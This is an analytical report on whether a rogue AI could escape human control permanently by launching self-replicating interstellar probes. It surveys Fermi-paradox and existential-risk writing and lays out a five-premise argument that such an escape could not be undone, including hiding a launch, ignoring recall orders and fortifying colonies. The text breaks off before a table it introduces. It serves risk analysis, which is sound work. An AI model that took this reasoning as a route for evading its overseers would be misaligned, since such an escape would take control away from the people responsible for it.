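# Interstellar self-replicating probes as an irreversible escape for a rogue AI

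## What self-replicating probes are and what an escape by one would mean

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them on to further destinations. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century. Most writing on such probes treats them as a cheap way to explore the galaxy, or asks why none from another civilisation has turned up here. They bear on AI risk because they might be sent by a rogue AI, an AI system that its makers no longer control and that pursues goals they did not intend. Even if people later shut down every copy of that system in the solar system, part of it might already have escaped.

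No such probe exists. A rogue AI would have to run mining, manufacturing and spaceflight without human help, which is well beyond present systems. The argument that a launch would be irreversible has no standard statement. Its parts come from work on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why a galaxy full of old stars shows no sign of other civilisations), warfare in space and AI risk, and many of their writers were addressing other questions.

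### The scenario in steps

A rogue AI first gains control of enough industry to build a seed probe, a small craft with just enough equipment and information to start industry at its destination. It launches the probe at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, written as *c* (0.5*c* is half the speed of light). The probe coasts for years or decades, then has to brake to avoid flying straight through the target system. It lands on an asteroid or a small moon, where it starts mining, collects energy and builds a colony, which in this report means the industry and computing that a probe sets up in a star system, whether or not anything lives there. After a build-up time, the period a probe needs after arrival before it can launch probes of its own, the colony sends out copies, and each copy repeats these stages at another star.

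The engineer Robert Freitas gave figures for these stages in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). His probe burns its main engine for four years to reach about 12% of light speed, coasts for 43 years to Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours, and brakes for roughly four more years. A 443-tonne package then lands on a moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory, which then produces a new starship every 500 years. Freitas meant to show that such a probe was plausible, and he assumed space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of 1980. Later proposals are faster and far smaller, but they follow nearly the same order of events.

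A self-replicating probe need not be hostile. A rogue AI might send a berserker probe, named after Fred Saberhagen's science fiction stories, which is a self-replicating probe built to destroy other life or civilisations. It might instead send a probe that only gathers matter and energy for the AI's own purposes.

### How a machine copies itself

Von Neumann explained how a machine could copy itself by using one set of instructions in two ways. The machine first follows the instructions to build the new machine, then duplicates them without interpreting them. The instructions therefore don't need to describe themselves, which answers an old objection that a machine cannot contain a full description of itself because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study,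 illustrates the method with a machine afloat in a sea of spare parts. The machine reads a tape, picks up a part, throws it back if it isn't the one the tape calls for, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. It then copies its tape onto the second machine's blank tape and switches that machine on.

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, give the same idea in symbols. Let *I* be the instructions, *A* a machine that copies instructions and *B* a machine that builds from them, and read the arrow as "creates":

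*I* + *A* → *I*

*I* + *B* → *A* + *B*

Together, *I*, *A* and *B* produce a second *I*, *A* and *B*. The logic is sound and nobody seriously disputes it. But it assumes a sea of spare parts, and a probe on an asteroid has only rock, metal and ice. Engineers use the term "closure" for a system's ability to supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that its own operation requires. The NASA study planned for a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon and treated closure as a central engineering problem.

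If closure can be achieved, growth is fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1979 comparison by a NASA working group of two ways to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. A plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that also made more plants would need less than 20.

The same arithmetic applies between the stars. One probe becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, just over a million after twenty, and about 275 billion after 38. That is more than the 250 billion stars that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give for the Milky Way. At one doubling every thousand years, roughly the pace of Freitas's design, the copying would take 38,000 years. The flights would take much longer. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*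 (Wiley, 2011) cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy.

Growth of this kind adds little for most of its course. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how long it would take to dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors around a star that captures much of its light. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy from each batch of collectors for further mining. Dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the mass is removed in the last four. A colony that grew this way would stay small for decades and then become very large within a few years, which matters to anyone hoping to remove it.

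One working probe might be enough. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that it could in principle fill the universe, and that its descendants could long outlive the species that sent it. Such exponential growth assumes that most copies work, but the paper also notes that probes might face the same limits on spread and survival as living organisms. If so, they could find it almost as hard as a biological species to travel widely.

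### Why an AI could travel as data and a small factory

Armstrong and Sandberg write that a ship carrying several couples, life support, databases and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons and could not accelerate hard. An AI would not need a human crew or life support. At the storage density of DNA, under three grams would hold all the data the world then contained, by an estimate they cite, and they conclude that an AI and its blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams. They assume 30 grams for the whole self-copying payload, including manipulator arms, and take Freitas's 500 tons as the upper limit.

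The 30-gram figure is somewhat doubtful because it rests on an analogy with acorns and bacteria, and no known engineering leads to it. Storing a mind is also much easier than running one. Extrapolating from hardware trends as of 2018, Hein and Baxter projected that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in 2050–2060. A seed probe might avoid carrying that weight by bringing a modest controller and building larger computers on arrival, but the controller alone would then have to do the hardest part of the job, which is setting up the first mines and workshops in a place nobody has seen close up.

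Later travel becomes even easier once a colony has a receiver. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that is transmitted between star systems at light speed and runs on hardware already in place at the destination. An AI still at large on Earth could therefore send newer versions of itself to its colony. Wiley adds that a civilisation of machine minds could explore and settle a system in a single voyage. Humans would have to send machines ahead to prepare a habitat and then follow, whereas an AI would be settled as soon as its computers were running.

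### How far off the technology is

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimated that a small probe, under 100 kilograms, could copy 70% of its own mass with current or near-term methods. Its microchips and other microelectronics would have to be brought from Earth. That is a good figure for exploring asteroids but falls well short of what an escape requires, because a probe that cannot make chips can produce only as many copies as its stock of chips allows. They also thought that full self-replication would need something like artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human ability.

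According to Beren Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a probe to another galaxy must withstand the launch, last for billions of years, survive collisions at close to light speed, steer and brake, build a civilisation's industry from scratch, and keep its information and goals intact throughout. Millidge considers this far beyond today's engineering but sees no fundamental obstacle. A probe to a nearby star would need to last for decades instead of billions of years, but starting an industry from bare rock would be just as hard.

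Forecasts of when anyone could build a self-replicating probe vary widely. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers self-replication a near-term capability, though he doubts that AI based on language models suits work in the physical world. In June 2026 Elon Musk wrote that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would make the first von Neumann probe, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot. The robots and panels would supply labour and power, but the probe would also need a source of chips. An earlier forecast gives reason for caution, since Freitas and Merkle quote the head of NASA, Robert Frosch, saying in 1979 that the necessary development might take a decade or so.

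*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) notes that nobody has built a self-replicating factory and suggests that one may need the work of trillions of experts. But a very capable AI could do large amounts of expert work, so estimates that assume human engineers are a poor guide to how long such an AI would take.

### The distances involved

A light year is the distance light covers in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. No message or pursuer can travel faster than light. The table gives approximate distances and flight times at two example speeds, leaving out the time for speeding up and braking.

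| Journey | Distance in light years | Time for a message, one way | Flight at 0.1c | Flight at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.25 | 4.25 years | 42.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 | 100,000 years | 1 million years | 200,000 years |
| To the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 25 million years | 5 million years |

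Even from the nearest star, a probe's reply to a message from Earth would arrive eight and a half years after the message was sent. Probes could spread at most through the reachable universe, the region that a craft leaving now at up to light speed could eventually reach as space expands. This region contains billions of galaxies and shrinks as time passes.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

If a rogue AI escaped on a self-replicating probe, nobody could recall it. A radio order to turn back would reach the probe, since radio outruns any spacecraft, but an AI fleeing its makers would be unlikely to build a probe that obeys them. Freitas expected each replicating craft to become "an independent agent" even when its senders were friendly. Shutting down the AI on Earth would not stop the probe either, because Wiley observes that such probes can continue after the society that launched them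 has died.

An interceptor may still be able to catch a probe that can no longer be recalled. This depends on their relative speeds and on the probe's head start, which is the time between the rogue launch and the first launch by an aligned expansion (the settlement of space by humans, or by AI systems that act on human values). Wiley argues that one probe could not easily chase down another between the stars, but that argument concerns a mutant probe hunting its own kind with similar engines. A civilisation that launches a faster craft soon after the rogue probe would have a better chance.

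Even if nobody catches the probe, the colony it founds might still be open to attack. That depends on whether war between stars is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Defenders would have a star's energy and a planet's worth of material at hand. Attackers might have relativistic kill vehicles, projectiles that destroy by impact at a large fraction of light speed. An attack would have a much better chance against a colony that is still a few mines than against a finished Dyson swarm.

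The last meaning concerns whether the lost value can ever be recovered. A colony that nobody can dislodge might hold only a few stars while aligned expansion takes the rest of the galaxy, and the permanent loss would then be small. By contrast, Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), counts self-replicating machines among the things that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. One reply to Stone's essay argues that a civilisation could defend itself against such probes, so they would not threaten its existence. Both sides can agree that a probe has escaped for good and still disagree about how much is lost. The loss can also outlast the colony. If clearing the rogue AI out of a region takes a million years, the matter and energy it has used up are still gone, and so are any galaxies that have moved out of reach in the meantime.

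## How the idea of runaway probes reached the debate about AI

### Von Neumann's theory and the first stories

Von Neumann studied self-reproduction as a problem in logic, and Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that he ever connected it with space travel. He began with a machine in a sea of spare parts, then moved to a grid of cells, which was easier to analyse. Each cell changes its state by fixed local rules, and a "machine" is a pattern of cells that can build a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. According to *Von Neumann Probes* (2026), his colleague Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann died in 1957, and it was published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Other writers later named the probes after him, which Freitas and Merkle regard as a mistake.

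Science fiction writers described self-replicating machines in space well before scientists did. In A. E. van Vogt's *The Voyage of the Space Beagle* (1950), self-replicating factories fill a galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) discusses Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), in which an automated factory on Earth fires out pellets of tiny machines that build new factories. One character wonders whether some of the pellets could reach escape velocity.

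Fred Saberhagen's berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, made the machines hostile. Berserkers are intelligent weapons left over from a war between two alien species. They try to destroy all life, and their bases build more of them. They work as designed, pursuing a fixed goal competently, and nobody can call them off. In that respect they resemble a rogue AI more than most of the probes that scientists went on to discuss.

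According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Michael Arbib made the first proposal for self-replicating interstellar probes in the scientific literature in 1974. Arbib imagined a machine that builds itself out of interstellar gas and reproduces each time it has travelled a set distance, so that a sphere of evenly spaced machines expands from the home planet. He also asked, "What if they start to mutate?", so scientists' concern about copying faults dates back to the first proposal.

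### Tipler's case that probes should already be here

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart based an argument on the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists the explanations that Hart considered: interstellar travel is impossible, other civilisations choose not to travel, they haven't had time to get here, or they came in the past. Hart rejected the second explanation because every civilisation would have to make that choice at all times. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) retells the argument and notes that a single exception could fill the galaxy.

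Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, extended Hart's argument in 1980 by replacing living settlers with self-replicating probes, which need no life support. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he wrote that such probes could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the day, at a lower initial cost than running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so probes from any civilisation that reached our level even slightly before us on that timescale should be here by now. Nobody has found any, so Tipler concluded that no such civilisation exists.

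Tipler spelled out his assumptions in a 1982 reply to his critics, printed after their letters in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. His probe carries a payload of 1,000 tons and travels at 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. It brakes by rocket in the outer part of the target system and heads for asteroids or comets, which Tipler expected to find around all stars, so it doesn't need a suitable planet. He assumed that fuel would dominate the cost, priced it like gasoline, and arrived at 3 to 30 billion dollars. At 30 kilometres per second, crossing the whole galaxy would take a billion years. His timetable of 300 million years would require a speed closer to 100 kilometres per second, though either time is short enough for his argument.

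Tipler also assumed that somebody would want to pay for the probes. The astronomer Frank Drake thought this was the argument's basic weakness, calling it "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He wrote that few societies would fund a mission that might or might not accomplish something 100,000 years later. A mission that reported back within about a century would have to fly at around a tenth of light speed, and Drake estimated that it would need 10²² joules or more, as much energy as the United States would produce from all sources in 100 years. Tipler answered that the energy would come from fusion explosions set off behind the craft, not from the power grid, and that Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The physicist Jonathan Katz made the more basic objection that nobody had any evidence that people could build machines able to turn rocks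 into rockets. He also wrote that a forecast of 100 years was conveniently "long enough that one won't be around to be proven wrong".

The argument about rogue AI requires a weaker claim than Tipler's. He had to show that probes were so attractive that some civilisation would certainly have sent them, because otherwise their absence proves nothing. An escape requires only one sender that is able and willing. Drake's point about patience and public money has little force against an AI that doesn't depend on taxpayers and could wait thousands of years for a result. Katz's objection still applies, because an AI that cannot build a working replicator cannot use one to escape, whatever its motives.

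### The reply from Sagan and Newman

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, raised a different problem in the same set of letters. He questioned whether a civilisation that plans thousands of years ahead would be wise to release machines that double without limit. No template guarantees perfect copying, Benford wrote, and cosmic rays would steadily alter the probes. Their motivations might change, and they might compete with their makers for raw materials or even return home to destroy the biosphere. He thought a careful society would keep its probes nearby, which he guessed meant within a few hundred parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). He also expected self-reproducing machines to cause trouble on Earth in the twenty-first century.

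Carl Sagan and William Newman put a similar worry at the centre of their reply to Tipler, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983). Centauri Dreams notes that they assumed probes would copy themselves much faster than Tipler had supposed. Unchecked probes would then have consumed a large share of the galaxy's raw material by now, and astronomers would have noticed. Because astronomers see no sign of this, Sagan and Newman inferred that other civilisations may well exist but have recognised the danger and refused to build the probes. Wiley describes the fault they had in mind as a mutation that leads probes to wipe out the home world, or to escape every limit on their reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

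The stars of the Milky Way weigh something like 10⁴¹ kilograms. If nothing interrupted the doubling, a 1,000-ton probe that doubled every 17,000 years would convert that much matter into copies of itself after about 116 doublings, or about two million years. A real swarm using Tipler's rockets could not keep to this schedule, because a craft moving at 30 kilometres per second covers only 200 light years in that time. The copies in the middle would run out of material while those at the edge were still travelling. Most of a star is also hydrogen and helium, which are of little use for building machines. Consuming a galaxy this quickly would therefore take much faster craft as well as faster copying.

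Tipler took the lack of any sign of extraterrestrials to mean that none exist, while Sagan and Newman took it to mean that any that do exist are careful. The observation alone cannot decide between these explanations. In 1983 Freitas suggested more modestly that it rules out only civilisations that exploit everything in reach, and that there could be millions of others living quietly.

The argument from restraint fails if even one civilisation in the history of the galaxy is reckless, a weakness Hart had already identified. Ellery adds that civilisations have many reasons to send probes, including scouting, insurance against disaster at home and the advantage of arriving first. Tipler had conceded the danger of mutation in his original paper, but answered that engineers could build in checks that stop any faulty copy from working at all.

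Wiley distinguishes three ways in which a runaway probe could arise. A malevolent civilisation might release one deliberately, a civilisation slightly ahead of ours might recklessly build a crude one, or a far more advanced civilisation might build a brilliant one for peaceful exploration that then goes wrong. He thinks that Sagan and Newman were picturing the crude probe and Tipler the brilliant one. He dismisses deliberate release, the case most relevant to a rogue AI, because neither side had been thinking about it.

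Wiley defends the brilliant probe by arguing that it would easily recognise when one of its offspring was badly abnormal. This ability is reassuring if the probe's goals are good, but it would also preserve bad goals in its descendants.

### Deadly probes and malicious senders

The astronomer and novelist David Brin treated destructive probes as a serious explanation for why we have found no sign of other civilisations. In *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin (1983) catalogued the factors that determine how likely contact is, from widely accepted ones to extreme ones such as "deadly probes". If some civilisation once released machines that destroy others shortly after they discover radio, that single release would be enough to explain the silence, without assuming that life is rare, that intelligence seldom evolves, or that starflight is too expensive.

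Sagan and Newman feared probes that would turn whole planetary systems into copies of themselves, and such probes ought to be visible from a great distance. Brin's probes only kill technological species and would leave the stars looking much as they did before, so a normal-looking sky is weaker evidence against them than against Sagan and Newman's. The best evidence that none are nearby is that people have used radio for more than a century and are still here. In *Xenology*, a popular account, Brin compares the machines to Saberhagen's berserkers and imagines that a civilisation released them by accident.

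In about 2015, Charlie Stross, another science fiction writer, joined an online exchange about ways humanity might destroy the solar system. In his scenario, the probes do harm because their senders intend it, not by accident. The senders are "griefers", a word from online games for players who enjoy ruining the game for everybody else. According to The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, the griefers build a self-replicating probe and program it to look for systems with plenty of planetary material. There it takes the planets apart and turns them into a Matrioshka brain, a vast network of solar-powered computers that captures all the star's light. The brain scans nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or artificial radio signals. In the version that Jordan Stone quotes in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the probes also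 build lasers powered by whole stars and fire them at any planet with signs of technology.

Stross's conclusion is that "it only has to happen once". The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *N* independent actors could each release such a probe, and each has a probability *p* of ever doing so, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 10,000 actors has a one in a thousand chance of releasing a probe, the probability that nobody releases one is about 1 in 22,000. Sagan and Newman's argument needed every civilisation to be prudent, which is a lot to assume when there are so many actors. The same calculation explains why Stone thinks a galactic civilisation's size might be a disadvantage. Spreading out protects people from most disasters, but every new colony is another place where someone might build a probe.

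The formula assumes that the actors are independent and that nobody intervenes. If each actor could watch its neighbours and destroy a probe before it multiplied, adding actors might make everybody safer. For an escape from Earth, the relevant actors are the AI systems that could gain control of enough industry in space before anyone can reliably stop a launch. There might be very few of them, but the chance that any one of them would try could be far higher than one in a thousand.

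### From alien machines to our own

Most of this literature was about what alien machines might do to us. Benford was an early exception, and Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, later addressed the reverse case explicitly. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, Michaud (2013) observed that for forty years nearly all published work on the effects of contact had assumed that aliens would affect us, and he considered instead what humans might do to them.

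The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks, as Ellery summarises it, includes both runaway nanotechnology (tiny machines that copy themselves until they have used up everything around them) and extermination by a malignant superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A probe sent by a rogue AI would combine the uncontrolled copying of the first with the powerful, wrongly motivated mind of the second. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used self-replicating probes to estimate how many stars a technologically mature civilisation could reach, and so how much is at stake in the arrival of very powerful AI. In that argument, the winner on Earth uses probes to settle the rest of space, which is a different case from an AI that launches a probe before losing on Earth.

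Armstrong and Sandberg, working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Eternity in six hours" in 2013 as a contribution to the Fermi paradox. They argued that if humans could one day send probes to other galaxies with fairly few resources, other civilisations could too, which makes the lack of any sign of them harder to explain. A year later Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the same calculations in a discussion of AI. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, he asked Sandberg how hard it would be for a civilisation on Earth to colonise the stars with the help of artificial general intelligence. Sandberg thought that settling most of the Milky Way would be straightforward under the paper's technological assumptions, though much of the engineering remained to be worked out.

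In the interview, Sandberg also listed research he wanted to see. He asked whether an occupied galaxy could keep out replicating probes, since the balance between attack and defence could shape a civilisation's very long-term plans, including how many resources it must devote to defence. He also asked whether the first party to industrialise the solar system would gain so large a lead that others would be tempted into an arms race. The interview doesn't discuss an AI fleeing its makers, but the answers to these questions would matter a great deal to such an AI and to anyone trying to stop it.

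Ellery wrote about self-replication as an engineer who is trying to achieve it. He came across the dispute between Tipler and Sagan as a student, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, and has since worked on making motors and electronics from material a probe could find in space. In his 2022 paper, he argues that a replicator could exceed its programming only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own software, and that its designers could fairly easily withhold these abilities. They could also store its control system in a form it cannot alter, limit how many times it can copy itself, and use error-correcting codes to stop it from evolving.

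These are sensible precautions against a machine drifting from its makers' goals, but they offer much less protection if the maker is an AI that has escaped human control. An AI that had designed its own spacecraft would probably already be able to inspect and redesign itself, and it would have no obvious reason to limit its copies. It would still have a use for error correction, because a mutated probe would no longer serve it.

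The main change between the writing of the early 1980s and the concern about AI is the source of the danger. Benford, Sagan and Newman feared that a well-meant probe would go wrong in copying, so the size of the danger depended on error rates and how well engineers could control them. With a rogue AI, the probe may work exactly as its designer intended. The danger then depends on whether such an AI gets built, whether it can reach space with enough equipment, and whether it would want to leave. Benford's deranged probe falls between these cases, since its altered motivations give it a purpose, but one it acquired by accident.

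Stone's 2025 essay makes the closest link between probes and superintelligence. It lists them as separate threats to a galactic civilisation, but adds that a superintelligence could use all the other threats. Stone considers both certainly possible and estimates the chance that they would end such a civilisation, once released, at 75% for self-replicating machines and 80% for superintelligence. These estimates are personal guesses, not based on a model. Stone's superintelligence controls more than the resources of a whole star system and threatens a civilisation that has already spread across the galaxy. An AI escaping from Earth would start with one small probe and face opponents who had barely left Earth.

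## The case that one successful launch could never be undone

The case that an escape would be permanent has five premises. If all of them are true, a single launch is enough.

1. A capable AI with large-scale goals would want to send self-replicating probes to other stars.
2. An AI that controlled enough industry could afford to launch one.
3. Nobody could reliably prevent the launch or catch the probe afterwards.
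4. Nobody could remove a colony once the probe had established it.
5. The colony and its descendants would take, or endanger, a large part of the future.

"Large-scale goals" are goals that an AI could always pursue further with more matter and energy, such as making as many copies of something as possible. An AI whose only goal was to finish a small task and stop would have little reason to leave.

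The conclusion needs all five premises, so someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument only 33%. But the premises aren't independent. An AI that could set up a self-copying factory on an asteroid would probably also be good at hiding a launch and fortifying a colony, so if one premise holds for a very capable AI, the others tend to hold too. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also notes that senders can launch machine probes in large numbers and tolerate many failures. People would have to stop every probe, because the AI would succeed if even one arrived and multiplied.

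### Who supports which premise

Few writers assert all five premises. Ivliev argues that once AI runs industry beyond a civilisation's home planet, interstellar expansion becomes so useful, and takes so few resources, that not every civilisation would refuse it. He estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors in space would produce in a few hours. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists several motives for sending self-replicating probes, including scouting for threats and, following Bostrom, making the most of astronomical resources. The resource motive best fits an AI with large-scale goals.

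Ivliev expects the probes to copy themselves in a slow, controlled way, because a strategic AI would see runaway replication as a danger to itself. In his scenario, the senders keep the power to shut down each probe. If a rogue AI were the sender, it would hold that power, so careful copying would not make the escape reversible.

The premise that nobody could catch the probe has the weakest support. In a reply to a reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone wrote that catching up with an interstellar mission would become hard if the travellers built self-replicating probes. But in the essay itself, Stone wrote that faster craft launched later could probably overtake a mission launched in the next couple of decades. Both remarks are about human settlers, who might not be in a hurry or trying to get away.

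The best theoretical support for the claim that nobody could remove a colony comes from Sandberg and Armstrong's short paper *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012). They asked how something could last forever if each copy of it has a fixed chance, *μ*, of being destroyed in every period. If *N* copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is *μ*^*N*. If the number of copies is fixed, this will eventually happen. But if the survivors quickly replace lost copies, and the number of copies grows in proportion to the logarithm of time, the chance of surviving forever stays above zero.

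Logarithmic growth is extremely slow. If each copy has a 10% chance of destruction per century, a suitable schedule would require only about nine copies after a million centuries. A colony that doubled even a few times would be far ahead of that schedule, so accidents alone are unlikely to destroy a self-replicating AI that has reached several stars. A determined enemy is more dangerous because it would threaten all the copies at once. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that indefinite survival is impossible if a risk shared by the whole population never falls towards zero.

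### A mathematical version

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, comes close to putting the later part of the argument into equations. He models an "infection", meaning any self-spreading technology that leaves a region without observers like us. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance per unit of time of starting an infection, which then spreads outwards at a fixed speed and permanently takes over every galaxy it reaches. In a universe that isn't expanding, the share of galaxies taken over after a time *T* is

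*f* = 1 − exp[−*λT* − (π/3)*nλu*³*T*⁴]

Here *λ* is the rate at which each galaxy starts infections, *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and *u* is the speed of spread. The first term in the exponent covers infections that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second covers infections that arrive from elsewhere. The second term grows with the fourth power of time because each infected region grows with the cube of time while new ones keep appearing.

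The expansion of the universe slows this growth, and Kipping's main calculation accounts for that. He finds that infections spreading at 0.1*c* would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had started one, assuming they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many infections would raise the filled share from half to 99.9%.

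These results support the premise that a single launch could affect a very large part of the future, but not the premise that a colony is impossible to remove, because Kipping assumes permanent takeover from the start. He does cite one study that bears on removal, by Forgan in 2019, which found that releasing predator probes to hunt the others would not generally reduce their numbers by much. But a civilisation with the resources of many stars would have other ways to attack a colony.

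### The stronger version: a danger to everyone settled afterwards

In the basic argument, the escaped AI does harm by taking resources that others could have used. In a stronger version, it also endangers every civilisation that later settles space, however far that civilisation spreads. Stone's 2025 essay gives the fullest argument for the stronger version, although it is about self-replicating machines in general, not an AI fleeing Earth.

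An existential risk is usually defined as a threat to humanity's entire long-term potential. Stone defines a galactic existential risk as an event that could destroy "the long-term potential of an arbitrarily large spacefaring civilisation". This excludes asteroid impacts and nuclear war, because settlements elsewhere would survive them. It also excludes exploding stars, which can harm several neighbouring systems but not a whole galaxy. Most of the remaining threats can spread by themselves. Stone counts probes that destroy most civilisations and prevent new ones from emerging, even if they don't kill everyone.

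Stone's 75% for self-replicating machines comes from a list of ten threats. Stone gives each threat a probability that it is possible at all and a probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if someone set it off. Self-replicating machines get 100% and 75%. Vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the change spreads at light speed, gets 50% and 100%. Multiplying each pair ranks self-replicating machines second, behind artificial superintelligence.

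The 75% reflects Stone's view in 2025 that attackers would eventually win any war in space. On this view, a probe that could observe its target's defences and redesign itself would find a weapon that beat them. Stone acknowledged that most people they had discussed this with disagreed. Lukas Finnveden objected more narrowly, in a comment on the essay, that Stross's probes kill civilisations before they develop advanced technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could probably watch for dangerous machines and destroy them before they grew strong enough to threaten it.

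An escaped AI might not need spacecraft to harm other settlements. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers a misaligned superintelligence that tricks other planets into listening to its messages. Some civilisations might protect themselves by cutting off communication. With enough settlements, the future could still be very large even if only a minority survived. By Stone's definition, an AI that left this many survivors might not count as a galactic existential risk, though it would still do enormous damage.

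The basic argument and the stronger version rest on different assumptions about war between stars. If defence is much easier than attack, people could not remove the AI's colony, but the AI could not easily destroy theirs either. If attack is easier, everyone, including the AI, is in danger. Both arguments can succeed only if the conflict favours the AI. That might happen if the AI arrived first and had far more resources, or if its copies were small and well hidden while human settlements were large and easy to find.

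### Why Stone thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain

Stone extends the point that more colonies mean more chances for somebody to set off a catastrophe. The star systems of a galactic civilisation would be too far apart to govern closely, and each could act independently for billions of years, so even a rare event would become nearly certain. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale, but argues that motives hardly matter with so many actors and so much time.

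In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, calculated that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would have to keep the risk from each system to about one in ten trillion per century to keep its total risk at about 1% per century.

Ord also gave a simple model in which settling more planets first lowers and then raises the risk that civilisation ends. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilisation ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk per century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with about six planets, at roughly seven in a million, and rises to 63% with a million planets. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but the model shows how settling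 more planets can protect against local disasters while adding to a risk that everyone shares.

Stone concludes that a governance system would have to travel ahead of settlers or with them, and would need complete knowledge of the routes to a galactic catastrophe and the ability to detect and stop any activity that might lead to one. Stone would ban interstellar travel until such a system existed. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before it had an interstellar civilisation, and that this AI could do the governing. Stone agreed about the order but replied that what matters is when expansion becomes inevitable, which might be at the first colonising mission. If a rogue AI sends that mission, the AI on board would itself need governing.

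### The 2026 follow-up

Stone was less worried about probes a year later. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) still lists them among the four galactic threats that most concern Stone, but adds that they may be easy to defend against unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow in power. One possible defence is a large field of debris around each star system, which would destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. Stone also now expects physics to favour defenders. Stone puts the chance that any galactic existential risk is real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

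This is a large change from 2025, but it is less reassuring about a rogue AI than about a reckless colony in a settled galaxy. As far as anyone knows, every other star system is uninhabited, so Stone's exception for probes released into empty space describes an early escape from Earth almost exactly. Whether the probes would have time to grow depends on how soon somebody followed them.

The follow-up attributes the danger to three features of a galactic civilisation: its members are powerful, numerous and free to develop different aims. Removing any one of these would reduce the risk. For example, a civilisation could limit how much energy each member controls, which might prevent experiments that need the output of a star. Stone doesn't expect that limit to stop self-replicating probes, because they can start small. A more promising option for probes is to have similar AIs run every star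 system, so that none would choose to release a probe. But if the AIs shared a flaw, they might all make the same mistake.

### When a small risk adds up to certainty

The claim that a catastrophe is inevitable needs more than a risk above zero in every period. If the risk in period *t* is *p*ₜ, and each figure already takes account of survival so far, the chance of surviving *T* periods is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_*T*)

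If the risk stays constant, this product shrinks towards zero and disaster becomes certain in the long run. A risk that falls fast enough leaves some chance of surviving forever. Sandberg and Armstrong show that this happens when risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*^*α* with *α* greater than 1, because the total risk is then finite. The table compares three cases that all begin with a risk of one in four per century.

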